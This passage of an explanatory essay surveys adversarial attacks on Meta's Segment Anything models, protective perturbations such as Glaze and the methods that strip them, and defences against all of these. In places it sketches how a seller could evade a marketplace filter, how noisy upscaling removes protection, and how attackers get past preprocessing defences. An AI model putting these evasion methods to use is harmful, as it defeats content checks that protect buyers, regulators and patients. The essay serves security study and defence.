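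The score in an attack paper is therefore a poor guide to danger. If the tumour hasn't really shrunk and the mask covers 75 of its 100 pixels, the IoU is 75 per cent. That would be a weak result in an attack paper, but in this setting it could do more harm than an IoU of zero.

An empty result can be more harmful than a wrong outline when "nothing" is an ordinary answer, because people are less likely to notice it. Suppose software counts the fish in thousands of hours of underwater video. Most frames contain no fish, so one more zero looks normal, whereas someone might notice a bizarre outline. Similarly, a screening program that forwards only suspicious scans takes no further action when the model finds nothing. If 98 scans in 100 are healthy, the attacked scan is treated like those 98. In both cases, nobody asked the model to outline a particular object, so nobody expects a mask.

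The attack looks most useful to someone who wants to get past an automatic filter. An online marketplace might, for example, use SAM3 to look for banned goods in sellers' photographs. A seller of banned goods can alter his photograph, but he can't paint the item out because buyers have to see it. If SAM3 returns nothing, the listing goes up and no employee looks at it. The only remaining obstacles are compression and the choice of model, and he can keep uploading new versions until one gets through. The people harmed would be members of the public, not the marketplace's software team. This example is hypothetical, and Meta's announcements of SAM3 include no such use, but a developer planning one should worry about these attacks much more than the maker of a photo editor.

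### Printed patterns

The attacks on SAM described earlier all change the image file. Someone who wants to fool a car or a drone usually can't access the file, so they have to change the scene in front of the camera.

A faint perturbation is badly suited to attacking a model's view of a real street. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that noise computed for one image doesn't carry over to images taken from other angles or in other light. A universal pattern works on different photographs, but it still has to cover the frame and line up with its pixels, which nobody can achieve by printing a pattern over a whole street.

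Physical attackers therefore use patches, which are small printed areas with a strong, visible pattern. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) explains that the pattern has to work across many lighting conditions, rotations and perspectives, which takes large changes that people can easily see.

Printed patches can make a segmentation model mislabel objects in simple conditions. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), researchers computed a patch in simulation, printed it and stuck it on a real blue cylinder. The model, which had labelled the cylinder correctly without the patch, then labelled it as a cube.

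Road scenes have proved harder to attack. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes experiments by Nesti and colleagues in a driving simulator and in the real world. Their patches lowered accuracy, but the segmentation models were harder to corrupt than classifiers and detectors, presumably because a segmentation model makes a separate decision for every pixel, and a patch has to influence pixels far from it.

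Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested decals for vehicle roofs as seen from a drone overhead. They included physical limits in the calculation from the start. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones their printer could produce. They also allowed for the detail a camera loses. In one example each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across, and the camera averages away any detail smaller than a pixel.

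They compared each decal with a control of the same size, because anything stuck on a roof hides part of the vehicle. Hiding part of the vehicle explained most of the decals' apparent success against the detectors. When they photographed real printed decals, they detected no effect. But the test could not rule out a success rate as high as 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had given 12.1 per cent, so the decals may have worked as well as predicted or not at all.

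Earlier overhead tests, which Shrestha and colleagues review, also disagree. One group found that its patches on and near cars transferred to the physical world, while another concluded that the real threat might be lower than earlier work had suggested. Both groups attacked detectors, and none of the physical tests described here used SAM. A printed attack on SAM may well be possible, but it would take new work beyond printing out a DarkSAM pattern.

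### What the papers claim and what they tested

The DarkSAM paper warns about medical image analysis, but the team tested no medical images. Three of the paper's four datasets contain general photographs. Researchers use the fourth, Cityscapes, mainly to develop vision systems for self-driving cars. So DarkSAM is somewhat relevant to driving, but only if the attacker can alter the car's images after the camera takes them.

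Shen and colleagues describe an adversary who manipulates a vehicle's images to hide traffic signs or other vehicles, but they tested their attack on 200 photographs from SA-1B. The AdvPCS team named medicine and driving as applications but used four general video datasets. Neither paper attacks a complete driving system, which might also have radar or several cameras and would not rely on a person clicking on pedestrians.

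The results could still apply to scans, since an adapted medical model may share SAM's encoder. But scans look very different from photographs, and DarkSAM works partly by disturbing texture, so it might be more or less effective on them. These three papers are a reason to test medical models, which a hospital's developers could do with their own.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for attacks of this kind outside the laboratory. (A gradient shows an attacker which way to shift each pixel.) They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

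The researchers then obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been around for decades.

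The title is stronger than the evidence. On a closing slide, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Little has changed in newer work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion, still cites them for the absence of known cases in that field.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports 26 documented attack scenarios from 2016 to 2024 in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. That is about three a year, and not all were crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which reviews supposedly real-world cases drawn mainly from ATLAS, notes that academics carried out some of them without malice.

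The papers on DarkSAM, AdvPCS and the region attack cite no cases of someone attacking a SAM user. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors and press reports, and newspapers are unlikely to report that a model failed to outline an object. A crash or a death would probably lead to an investigation, so the lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against frequent, serious harm than against small harms that nobody traced to an image.

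Apruzzese and colleagues think real attackers choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam detection, for example, mixes machine learning with other techniques at every layer, and an attacker has to get past all the layers.

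By the same reasoning, most people who control an image and want to hide something in it will crop it, blur it or paint over it. A perturbation is worth the effort only when the object must stay visible to people but go undetected by software. But this reasoning assumes that attackers have to compute the perturbation themselves. Someone who downloads a finished universal pattern doesn't, so what attackers have done so far is a weaker guide to what they would do with such a pattern.

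## Can people use the same attacks to protect their images?

The friend in the holiday photograph wants people to see her, so she can't crop or blur herself out. But she doesn't want a stranger to cut her out with one click and paste her into an advertisement or a fake news picture. If she adds a perturbation to stop him, she is the "attacker", and the "victim" is a stranger who never had her permission to use her image.

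### A right to be unsegmented

Lu, Yang and Wang (2024) designed an attack to protect images from segmentation in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*. They worry about people cutting artwork and product designs out of other people's images, or using cut-outs to make misleading news, and they want to give every image "the right to be unsegmented". In the supplement, they imagine users treating their pictures before uploading them to public websites.

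The friend can't know which model a stranger will use, so her perturbation has to work on models other than the one used to compute it. Lu and colleagues found that attacks which push the embedding away from its clean version, as Croce and Hein's does, changed it a lot on the model used to compute them but hardly at all on another model. Pulling the embedding towards that of a different, natural-looking picture worked on both. They suggest that pushing the embedding away produces features unlike those of any real image, which another model may ignore as noise.

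Their method therefore starts by making a target picture. A program warps copies of the photograph by shifting their pixels, then combines patches from them, so that the friend's shirt no longer lines up with her shoulders but the fabric still looks like fabric. The program favours warped pictures with embeddings that a small perturbation can nearly reach. It then computes a perturbation that moves the photograph's embedding away from its original position and towards the warped picture's. The photograph she posts looks normal, but SAM tends to draw outlines that fit the warped version.

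Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on the smallest SAM, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on 1,000 images containing 98,875 masks. FastSAM is a faster model by another group, trained on 2 per cent of SAM's data. All figures are in per cent.

| Model tested | mIoU | Masks with IoU below 50 | Masks with IoU below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest SAM | 51.53 | 43.89 | 20.79 |
| Middle SAM | 66.07 | 26.44 | 12.27 |
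| Largest SAM | 68.96 | 23.42 | 10.23 |
| FastSAM | 28.83 | 69.95 | 59.63 |

The method beat six others on every model, but it protects images only weakly. On the largest SAM, about three masks in four still overlapped the true one by at least half. The paper's table has no scores for unattacked images, so some of the masks that fell below that level may be the models' ordinary mistakes. This matters most for FastSAM, whose mIoU was only 38.13 even under the least effective attack.

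Computing the perturbation on the two smaller SAMs together barely helped against the largest, whose mIoU fell only to 68.35. The attack also failed to transfer to SEEM, a segmentation model trained on images with category labels.

When the attack does work, it usually distorts the mask instead of emptying it. A distorted mask protects the friend just as well, since nobody can do much with a cut-out of half her arm and a patch of sand.

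### Why researchers side with the system

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) argued that people could use adversarial attacks to resist facial recognition and other systems that monitor them, but that researchers overlooked this use because of the field's values. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Albert and colleagues read these statements in 88 papers on attacks and defences. In 62 of them, the authors treated resistance to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. In 38, they described attackers as bad and defenders as good, while 8 statements rejected that view.

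Albert and colleagues object that machine learning tends to benefit whoever has the most data and computing power, often a government. Making a surveillance system harder to fool helps its owner and hurts the people it watches, so whether robustness is desirable depends on whether the system itself is desirable.

This seems right, but the survey is weaker evidence that the field's assumptions obstruct protective work. It covers one conference in one year, and 58 of the 88 statements mainly restated the paper's conclusions, so many authors may have treated the statement as a formality. Researchers have also built protective tools since then. *UnSeg* (2024) describes a way to make photographs useless for training segmentation models, and *Temporal Unlearnable Examples* (2025) proposes something similar for personal video and object tracking. By August 2026 there was also a survey of such protective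 uses, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026).

These image perturbations help least against surveillance, even though concern about surveillance gives the argument for protective use much of its moral force. People can alter the images they upload, but not footage from a shop's camera or pictures that others take of them. Video they post themselves is a better candidate for protection, if they worry that someone will track them through it.

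### The photograph stays the same

Someone who perturbs a photograph to protect it gets only one attempt, because she can't change a copy that a stranger has already downloaded. He can try another model, wait for a better one or look for a way to remove the perturbation. Artists have faced this problem for several years, and researchers have tested the tools artists use much more thoroughly than any that protect images against segmentation.

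The best-known tool is Glaze, from the University of Chicago. It perturbs a picture so that an image generator trained on the picture learns the wrong style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). For each of ten artists, they trained a generator on 18 protected pictures and had it produce new images in that artist's style. Paid annotators compared these with images from a generator trained on the unprotected originals. If the protection had no effect, annotators should prefer each kind half the time.

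The most effective way to get around the tools was "noisy upscaling". The forger adds random noise to the protected picture, then runs it through an ordinary image-enlarging program, which replaces the noise and much of the perturbation with plausible detail. Afterwards, the median preference for images based on protected art was above 40 per cent for all three tools, close to the 50 per cent that would mean no protection.

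Glaze often failed even when nobody tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues used a standard training script instead of the Glaze team's own, and annotators preferred 30 per cent of the resulting images. By their calculation, Glaze's original evaluation implied that annotators would prefer at most 10 per cent. The friend's protection could fail in the same way if a stranger uses a different editing app. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) makes the point that an ordinary user of AI editing tools may defeat the protection without knowing it exists.

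The study has limits. Its judges were lay people because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part, and protection varied a lot between artists. But the Glaze team's tests confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly affected version 1 of Glaze.

Nightshade, also from Chicago, goes further than Glaze and tries to corrupt the generator's training. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used the protection tools themselves to make protected examples, then trained a model to recognise and remove the perturbations. The model detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images with no false positives, and it also worked on other tools. A public protection tool can't easily avoid this, because anyone can run it on a thousand pictures and study the results. Lu and colleagues released their code, so anyone can try the same approach against their method.

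### Is weak protection better than none?

Hönig and colleagues warn that protection tools can give artists false confidence. An artist who trusts a broken tool may post work she would otherwise have kept offline, and end up worse off than with no tool. People have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to LightShed's project page. One reason for publicising the tools' weakness is to warn artists, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*.

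The Glaze team thanked Hönig and colleagues for sharing their attack before publication and released version 2.1 with stronger protection against it. In its reply, the team pointed out that noisy upscaling also destroys detail in the art, particularly in faces and textured work. It also argued that imperfect protection is better than none, as with antivirus software and spam filters.

The comparison with antivirus software only partly works. An antivirus update protects the computer it is installed on, but a new version of Glaze can't protect a picture that a forger has already downloaded. The team says artists will treat their images again as needed, which helps only against people who haven't saved the old copy. Glaze's website acknowledges that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could leave previously protected art vulnerable, but it lists only two known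 attacks on Glaze and omits LightShed.

The Glaze team has a better argument, based on what artists were already doing. UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* quotes Shawn Shan, one of Glaze's developers, saying that most of the artists his team talked to had already acted against AI models. They had started taking work down or posting only low-resolution copies, which hurt their careers because they find jobs by posting their work. A tool that stops some forgers helps an artist who has to post anyway, but it does harm if it persuades someone to post a picture she would have kept private. Similarly, if the friend was going to share the photograph regardless, adding a perturbation does little harm, but it shouldn't be her reason for sharing it.

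### From image generators to segmentation

The percentages from these studies don't apply to segmentation, because forgers in the Glaze study trained a model on a set of pictures, while someone using SAM runs an already trained model on a single picture. People protecting their images still have the disadvantage of going first, because it comes from publishing the image and doesn't depend on the type of model.

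In one respect, images are probably harder to protect against segmentation than against style mimicry. The Glaze team can argue that removing a perturbation damages the art, making it a poor guide to the artist's style. But a stranger who wants to cut a person out of a photo only needs the person's outline. He can remove the perturbation from a copy, even if this degrades the picture, then get the mask from that copy and apply it to the photo he downloaded. This would work only if removing the perturbation restores SAM's mask, and Lu and colleagues didn't test compression or purification.

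He can also trace her outline by hand in a few minutes. *BlurGuard* (2025), which proposes a way to protect images from AI editing, acknowledges that such perturbations don't stop manual editing and don't help if an unprotected copy is online. Protection from segmentation should work best against software that collects thousands of pictures and skips any it can't segment, and worst against a stalker who wants her in particular.

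The friend can download SAM, click on herself in the image and see whether the perturbation works. This is an advantage over the artists, whose tools gave them no way to check how vulnerable they were. A successful test, though, is evidence only about the models she tried.

Perturbing an image to protect it can also backfire. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that perturbations sometimes made an AI editor follow the user's instructions more closely. Some privacy tools also rely on segmentation. Meta's demonstration site uses it to pixelate faces, and the protection method in *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) uses SAM to let users mark what they want to protect. If the friend perturbs a group photograph, a newspaper that later uses automatic blurring to hide everyone else's face may miss some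 of them.

### Who decides what counts as protection?

Different people could use the same program on their own images for very different purposes. A woman could use it to keep a data broker from picking her out of her holiday pictures. A man selling a used car could use it to keep the marketplace's software from detecting a dent in the door. A fishing company that has to send the authorities video from its decks could use it to keep the authorities' software from detecting protected fish the company has caught.

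The program does the same calculation for all three. Lu and colleagues compared their protective method with Attack-SAM under the same perturbation budget, and counted a lower mIoU as better for both. Any improvement that helps the friend is likely to help the seller and the fishing company too.

The three cases differ in whether anybody is entitled to a working result and in who is harmed if the software fails. The friend has no obligation to the data broker. The seller is offering his photographs as an honest record of the car, and a buyer who trusts the marketplace's check will overpay. The fishing company has a legal duty to provide footage that the authorities can use, and its evasion harms the fish stock and competitors who obey the rules. Ownership doesn't separate the cases, because all three own their images, and neither does visibility, because a person can still see the friend,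 the dent and the fish.

A good motive does not settle whether such an attack is acceptable. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) applies the term in its title to attacks with a legitimate human-rights or humanitarian motive, and requires that they not introduce new kinds of harm to society. Somebody still has to judge what is legitimate, and the parties will disagree. 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists Use of Glaze Nightshade as Abuse* reports one such disagreement in its title.

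The law can't always settle which uses are acceptable either. A government may have the legal right to search posted photographs for people at a protest, yet Albert and colleagues would consider resisting that search a good use of an attack. The fishing company could say that it is also resisting surveillance. To tell the two cases apart, we have to judge whether the surveillance is justified, as well as whether it is legal.

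None of this information is in the image, so a program can't check it before adding the perturbation. A defence can't check it either, so one that lets the authorities' software find the fish again could also let a stranger cut the friend out of an image.

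## Which defences work, and must an attack paper supply one?

A developer can defend SAM against attacked images by cleaning each image before the model processes it, changing the model's weights, or checking the output of the unchanged model. Any of these can make the system worse on ordinary images, which are nearly all the images most users have, so a test of a defence has to report scores on both ordinary and attacked images.

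### Altering the image or trimming the model

A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so altering the image before segmenting it might break the pattern. In the DarkSAM paper, Zhou and colleagues tried changing the contrast and brightness, but the attack still worked. They left SAM's weights alone because they thought changing them could damage what the model had already learned. They also tested UAP-SAM2 against digital spatter and changes in colour saturation. Stronger versions of these changes lowered the score on clean images but had little effect on the score on attacked ones. Their later AdvPCS tests gave similar results.

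These are weak defences to test against. Spatter imitates a dirty lens, which makes an image harder to segment but does little to remove a perturbation. Brightening a picture raises neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, so it mostly preserves the small differences between them that carry the pattern. Both later papers cite pixel deflection, a 2018 method designed to remove perturbations, but report results only for spatter and saturation. Noisy upscaling, which got round Glaze, would be a more serious test, and ordinary compression would be a more realistic one. Wang and colleagues left image corruptions out of their SAM3 defence tests, arguing that corruptions can lower performance on clean images so much that nobody can tell whether the defence works.

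Zhou and colleagues also tried pruning, which deletes a model's least important weights, normally to make it smaller. This could work as a defence if the perturbation relies on weights that ordinary images hardly need. On SAM2, a pruning ratio of 0.4 badly damaged segmentation of clean images but barely changed the score under attack. On SAM3, a ratio of 0.6 cut clean mIoU from about 70 per cent to below 5, while the score under attack stayed near zero.

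A defender who has a copy of a published universal pattern could look for it in incoming images and subtract it. This might stop an attacker who had only downloaded the pattern. But when Zhou and colleagues recomputed DarkSAM with eight different random seeds, it worked about equally well each time, so an attacker who can run the method could make a new pattern that no defender has.

### Training on attacked images

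The usual way to make a model resist perturbations is adversarial training. For each training image, the computer first looks for a perturbation that does as much damage as possible to the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model returns the right mask anyway. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

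where x is an image, y its correct mask, ε the perturbation budget and L the size of the model's error. The inner search, for δ, is an attack. If that search is feeble, the model learns to resist only feeble attacks.

Doing this with all of SAM's weights is expensive, and the model may forget much of what it knew. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, therefore retrained a tiny part of it. SAM's image encoder ends in a few convolutional layers, with about 600,000 of the model's 94 million weights. Long and colleagues split each layer's weight matrix W into three:

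W = U P Vᵀ

U and V determine which patterns the layer responds to, and P is a diagonal matrix that sets how strongly it responds to each. Training changed only P, which comes to 512 numbers, so the model keeps its existing features and learns to strengthen some and weaken others.

They retrained SAM on photographs from VOC, another collection of everyday scenes, attacked with a budget of 16/255. The table gives mIoU, in per cent, for the original SAM and then the retrained one. The last row shows their own attack, which disrupts the features that matter most for both click and box prompts.

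| Test | VOC | MS-COCO | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, clicks | 53.5 → 71.3 | 38.1 → 54.8 | 32.0 → 28.7 |
| Clean images, boxes | 87.1 → 80.9 | 78.8 → 64.2 | 94.0 → 74.0 |
| Attacked images | 6.4 → 35.0 | 5.9 → 29.6 | 8.1 → 36.0 |

The retrained model does far better on attacked images, but its masks are still poor, overlapping the correct ones by only a third. It also does much worse on clean images with boxes. On SA-1B, retraining lowers the score by 20 points on clean images and raises it by about 28 on attacked ones, so the average score improves only if more than about 42 per cent of the images are attacked. On VOC the break-even point is about 18 per cent. The average is a crude guide, because one missed tumour may matter more than a hundred ragged outlines, but few developers face such a high share of attacked images.

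Scores for clicks on clean images rose on two of the datasets, which is surprising for a defence. Each training mask covered a single object, so the model may have learned that a click on a shirt usually means the whole person. Some of the improvement on attacked images could also come from learning this, rather than from resistance to the attack.

Retraining more of the model gave worse results. When Long and colleagues adapted both the encoder and the decoder, the score for boxes on clean SA-1B images fell from 94.0 to 8.6, and the score under their attack reached only 11.8. They attribute this to overfitting. Zhou and colleagues therefore had some reason to worry about changing SAM's weights.

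The main gap is that Long and colleagues do not report recomputing any attack against the retrained model. Their results show that this model partly resists the kinds of perturbation they tested, but they don't establish that it would resist someone who downloaded it and attacked it directly. They also defended only the original SAM, although their attack works on SAM2 as well.

In the similarly named *ASAM*, Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) aimed to improve SAM's segmentation in general. They tuned it on "natural" adversarial examples, which are realistic-looking variations of a picture rather than pictures with a faint pattern added. *ASAM*'s project page says the work needed eight workstation graphics cards and 1 per cent of SA-1B, or about 110,000 images. Li and colleagues report better segmentation on a wide range of tasks, but a model can improve on ordinary images and still fail completely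 when someone adds a DarkSAM pattern.

### Three defences for SAM3

Wang and colleagues tested three defences against UCD, their universal pattern for SAM3. The table gives average precision for the two still-image defences, as a percentage averaged over five datasets.

| Defence | Clean images | Original pattern | Recomputed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 | – |
| Four phrasings | 16.55 | 2.03 | not reported |
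| Retrained output head | 60.62 | 20.84 | 32.28 |

To find a yellow school bus using four phrasings, a program prompts SAM3 with "yellow school bus", "a photo of yellow school bus", "all yellow school bus" and "the visible yellow school bus". It merges the results and keeps a candidate only if its average score is above the usual threshold of 0.5. If a bus scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 on these prompts, the average would be about 0.49 and the program would discard it, despite the 0.9 score from the plain phrase.

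With this defence, precision falls by about 15 points under attack instead of 41, mostly because the defence already disables the model on clean images. In relative terms, the attack does more harm with the defence than without it, since the defended model keeps 12 per cent of its clean precision under attack and the undefended one keeps 32 per cent. A gentler rule, such as keeping anything that at least one phrasing finds, might do less harm on clean images. It probably wouldn't do much against UCD, because UCD damages the image features whatever the phrase.

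The second defence is the partial retraining mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues retrained only the output head (the last stages of SAM3) and left the encoders unchanged. They used both clean and attacked images, and included phrases for things that weren't in the picture so that the model couldn't succeed by raising every presence score. Clean precision held up, but under the original pattern the retrained model was only 2 points better than the undefended one. On cgF1 it was worse, at 17.21 per cent against 20.49. The head still receives damaged features from the encoder.

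The third defence is a video filter that keeps an object only if its median score over several frames stays above the threshold and its mask overlaps enough with its mask in the previous frame. Wang and colleagues attacked the start of each 15-frame clip and measured precision on the clean frames that followed. When they attacked 14 frames, the filter reduced the loss of precision on the last frame from 10.36 points to 1.11. But it also cut precision on wholly clean clips from 53.94 to 38.32, below the 43.58 that the unfiltered model scored under attack. Precision on clean clips with the filter was also lower than precision under attack without it when they attacked one frame or seven.

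### When the attacker knows about the defence

The 32.28 in the table is odd. An attacker who recomputes the pattern against the retrained model knows more than one who reuses the old pattern, so the new pattern should do more damage. It did less. Since the old pattern is within the budget and the attacker can always use it, the defended model's score in the worst case can be no higher than the lower of the two results:

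worst case ≤ min(20.84, 32.28) = 20.84

The recomputation therefore missed a better pattern that Wang and colleagues already had, which suggests poor optimisation. The standard UCD run starts from random noise and makes only 200 updates, with settings chosen for the original model. It also lowers average precision only indirectly, through its penalties on scores and masks. After the model is retrained, a pattern could do well on those penalties without damaging the masks much. The obvious next steps would be to run the search for longer or start it from the old pattern.

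So the higher score can't be credited to the defence. Even 20.84 is only an upper limit on the model's worst-case score, because a better attack might push the score lower. Certifying that the model is robust would require a proof that no pattern within the budget can push the score below a stated figure, and failing to find such a pattern doesn't prove that none exists. Wang and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and conclude that UCD remains effective against both versions of the model.

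This mistake is common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences for classifiers, all published at leading machine-learning conferences. An adaptive attack is redesigned to target a specific defence. Hardly any defence papers tested against one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020, including almost all of these thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated every defence, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model under attack.

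They didn't need new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. The earlier researchers had often reused an attack that broke some other defence, without asking what would break their own. One defence, for example, made a model's output change so erratically that an attacker couldn't use the gradient. This hides the model's weakness without removing it, and an attacker can still search for it with methods that don't need the gradient.

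Some standard tricks for getting past defences apply directly to cleaning up images before segmentation. If a website removes noise from each upload with a program that the attacker can't calculate backwards through, the attacker can run the program normally but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when working out which way to shift the pixels. Tramèr and colleagues say this is often effective. If the website resizes each upload by a random amount, the attacker can average the calculation over many random sizes. A cleaning step might still help against patterns made by attackers who didn't know about it, who may be the most common kind, but that is all a test on old patterns can show.

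The thirteen defences were for classification, and Tramèr and colleagues are careful not to say that the ideas behind them have no merit. They also warn that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. If one standard attack fails against a defended SAM, that is therefore only weak evidence that the defence works.

### Safeguards around the model

Since none of these defences reliably restores the mask, a developer should assume that some attacked images will get through and limit the harm they can cause. The attack papers don't test the safeguards below, so the argument for them is based on how the attacks behave.

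The easiest defence to add is an alarm for masks that shouldn't be empty. Software can treat an empty mask after a click as an error, but an empty result for a typed phrase is often correct because the object may not be in the image. Suppose the online marketplace from earlier checks 10,000 photographs a day and 2 per cent of them show banned goods. The number it finds will typically vary by about 14 from day to day by chance, so staff couldn't tell from the total that ten sellers had altered their photographs to produce empty masks.

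It would be better for the marketplace to also prompt SAM3 for things that most product photographs contain, such as a table, a floor or a hand, and send the picture to an employee if SAM3 finds none of them. This control could catch UCD and AdvPCS because they damage SAM3's results for many kinds of phrases, not just the one that interests the attacker. It would miss the region attack by Shen and colleagues, which stops the model from finding objects only inside a chosen rectangle, and any attack that produces a plausible but wrong mask instead of an empty one.

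The marketplace could also check whether an image's embedding looks abnormal. But Lu and colleagues' protective method moves the embedding towards that of a natural-looking picture, so the change would be harder to spot. Tramèr and colleagues found that a similar method, copying the internal features of an ordinary image, gets past many defences designed to detect attacks.

A second model helps if the two models fail on different images. DarkSAM patterns that nearly disabled SAM did much less to SAM2, so comparing their masks would probably have revealed a problem. SAM3.1 would be a poor check on SAM3, because the UCD pattern works on both, and HQ-SAM would be a poor check on SAM, because DarkSAM patterns made for SAM also transfer to it. A model from another developer, trained on other data, would probably be a better check. Even then, an attacker who knows both models can try to compute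 one pattern that works against both, and the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke included combinations of several models. A second model also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent listings and employees review everything that either one flags, they may have to review up to 4 per cent of innocent listings.

People are hard to fool with a perturbation this faint, so an employee who looks at the seller's photograph will see the banned goods, but she may never be shown it. If employees check a random 1 per cent of the listings that SAM3 passes, a seller with one attacked listing has a 99 per cent chance of escaping the check. A seller with a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Random checks therefore protect reasonably well against large-scale abuse, but give almost no protection against an attack on a single important image.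 A reviewer in a hurry may also approve a mask that is slightly too small, an error that could mislead the doctor measuring a tumour.

Controlling where images come from can prevent the attack altogether. A hospital can send scans straight from the scanner to the model and use software to detect any change on the way. A company building a labelled dataset can take its own photographs of buses or buy them from a supplier it trusts. Neither measure helps if an insider alters the image before the check begins. A marketplace has to accept pictures from strangers, but it can keep the ones it rejects and look for near-copies, which makes it harder for a seller to keep uploading new versions until one passes. The seller can still test versions on his own copy of SAM3 and upload only the one that works.

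How a developer handles an empty result may matter more than any of these defences. If an empty result automatically publishes a listing or closes a patient's case, an attacker needs only one empty mask. If it moves the item down a queue that somebody eventually reads, the same attack only causes a delay. Reading the whole queue takes staff time, which a business that adopted SAM3 to avoid paying for staff may not want to provide.

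### "No attack without a defence"

A rule that conferences publish an attack only if the paper also supplies a working defence has some appeal. A DarkSAM pattern is easy to use once somebody has made it, and a developer who reads the paper learns that his product is vulnerable but not how to protect it. The people who designed the attack understand it best and are well placed to look for a defence, but they may get more credit for a new attack than for a modest improvement in resistance. Requiring a defence would make them do some of the work of finding one, and might discourage people from publishing a series of minor variations on an attack. Long and colleagues showed that this is possible by publishing an attack and a defence together.

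But *Robust SAM*, by Long and colleagues, would satisfy the rule, although it reports no attack recomputed against the defended model. The UCD paper, by Wang and colleagues, would fail, because it tests three defences, attempts an adaptive attack on one of them and reports that none is good enough. Those results are useful to a developer choosing a defence for SAM3, yet under the rule Wang and colleagues would have done better to stop after the test that looked best.

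Reviewers can't easily catch defences that don't work. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, all of which had passed peer review. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because breaking a defence properly can take as much work as designing it, and reviewers rarely have the time. If attack papers had to include a working defence, in practice they would include one that had passed only its designers' own tests. If a hospital then relied on that defence and dropped its human checks, patients could be less safe than if the paper had said plainly that there was no fix.

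Requiring a defence would also delay the most serious warnings longest, because the flaws that are hardest to fix would be published last. *Robust SAM* offered a partial defence two years after Attack-SAM. When Zhou and colleagues published UAP-SAM2, they said that nobody had yet designed a defence for SAM2. If researchers had waited for defences, developers would have spent those years building on the models without a public warning. Even without a technical fix, a warning would have let developers take precautions, such as having a person check the model's output.

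If every attack paper had to supply a defence, two kinds of useful paper would become almost impossible to publish. One kind shows that existing defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences without offering a replacement for each, yet anyone relying on those defences needed to know. They contacted the teams behind the defences beforehand and offered to share code or attacked images, and all but one team confirmed that the attacks worked. The other kind presents attacks that protect people. Publishing a defence against their own method would have required Lu and colleagues to explain how a stranger can strip the protection from someone's photograph.

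### A smaller duty

A more sensible requirement is that researchers test their attack against serious existing defences and tell developers what they can do. Researchers can meet this requirement even when every defence fails. It also takes much less work than inventing a new defence, since it needs some extra computing time rather than a research breakthrough.

The obvious weakness is that "serious" is vague. Zhou and colleagues tested defences in all three papers, and a reviewer using a checklist could have accepted spatter and pruning as sufficient. For a paper on SAM, I would expect tests of ordinary compression, a model retrained on attacked images, and at least one method designed to remove perturbations.

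The results should include the model's score on unattacked inputs with each defence switched on, since that score exposed the problem with the four-phrasing defence. A recomputed attack should do at least as much damage as the old one. If it doesn't, the researchers should keep searching for a stronger one or report that the search failed.

Usable advice for developers covers which versions are vulnerable, what the failure looks like and which uses to avoid. Attack papers already contain much of this, but developers have to find it in the tables. For example, DarkSAM patterns work less well against box prompts than against clicks, so an editing app could ask the user to draw a box when a click returns nothing. Zhou and colleagues found that extra clicks didn't restore the mask, so asking the user to click again is poor advice. Someone running an unattended filter needs to know that an empty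 result from SAM3 is not evidence that the picture is harmless.

This duty would still let researchers publish a severe attack that nobody can stop. Sometimes the right advice will be to stop using the model for a particular job, and some developers will ignore that advice or never see it. This risk is a reason to think hard about when to publish and how much to release, but a defence written to satisfy a conference rule wouldn't protect those developers either.

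## Does publishing an attack help attackers more than defenders?

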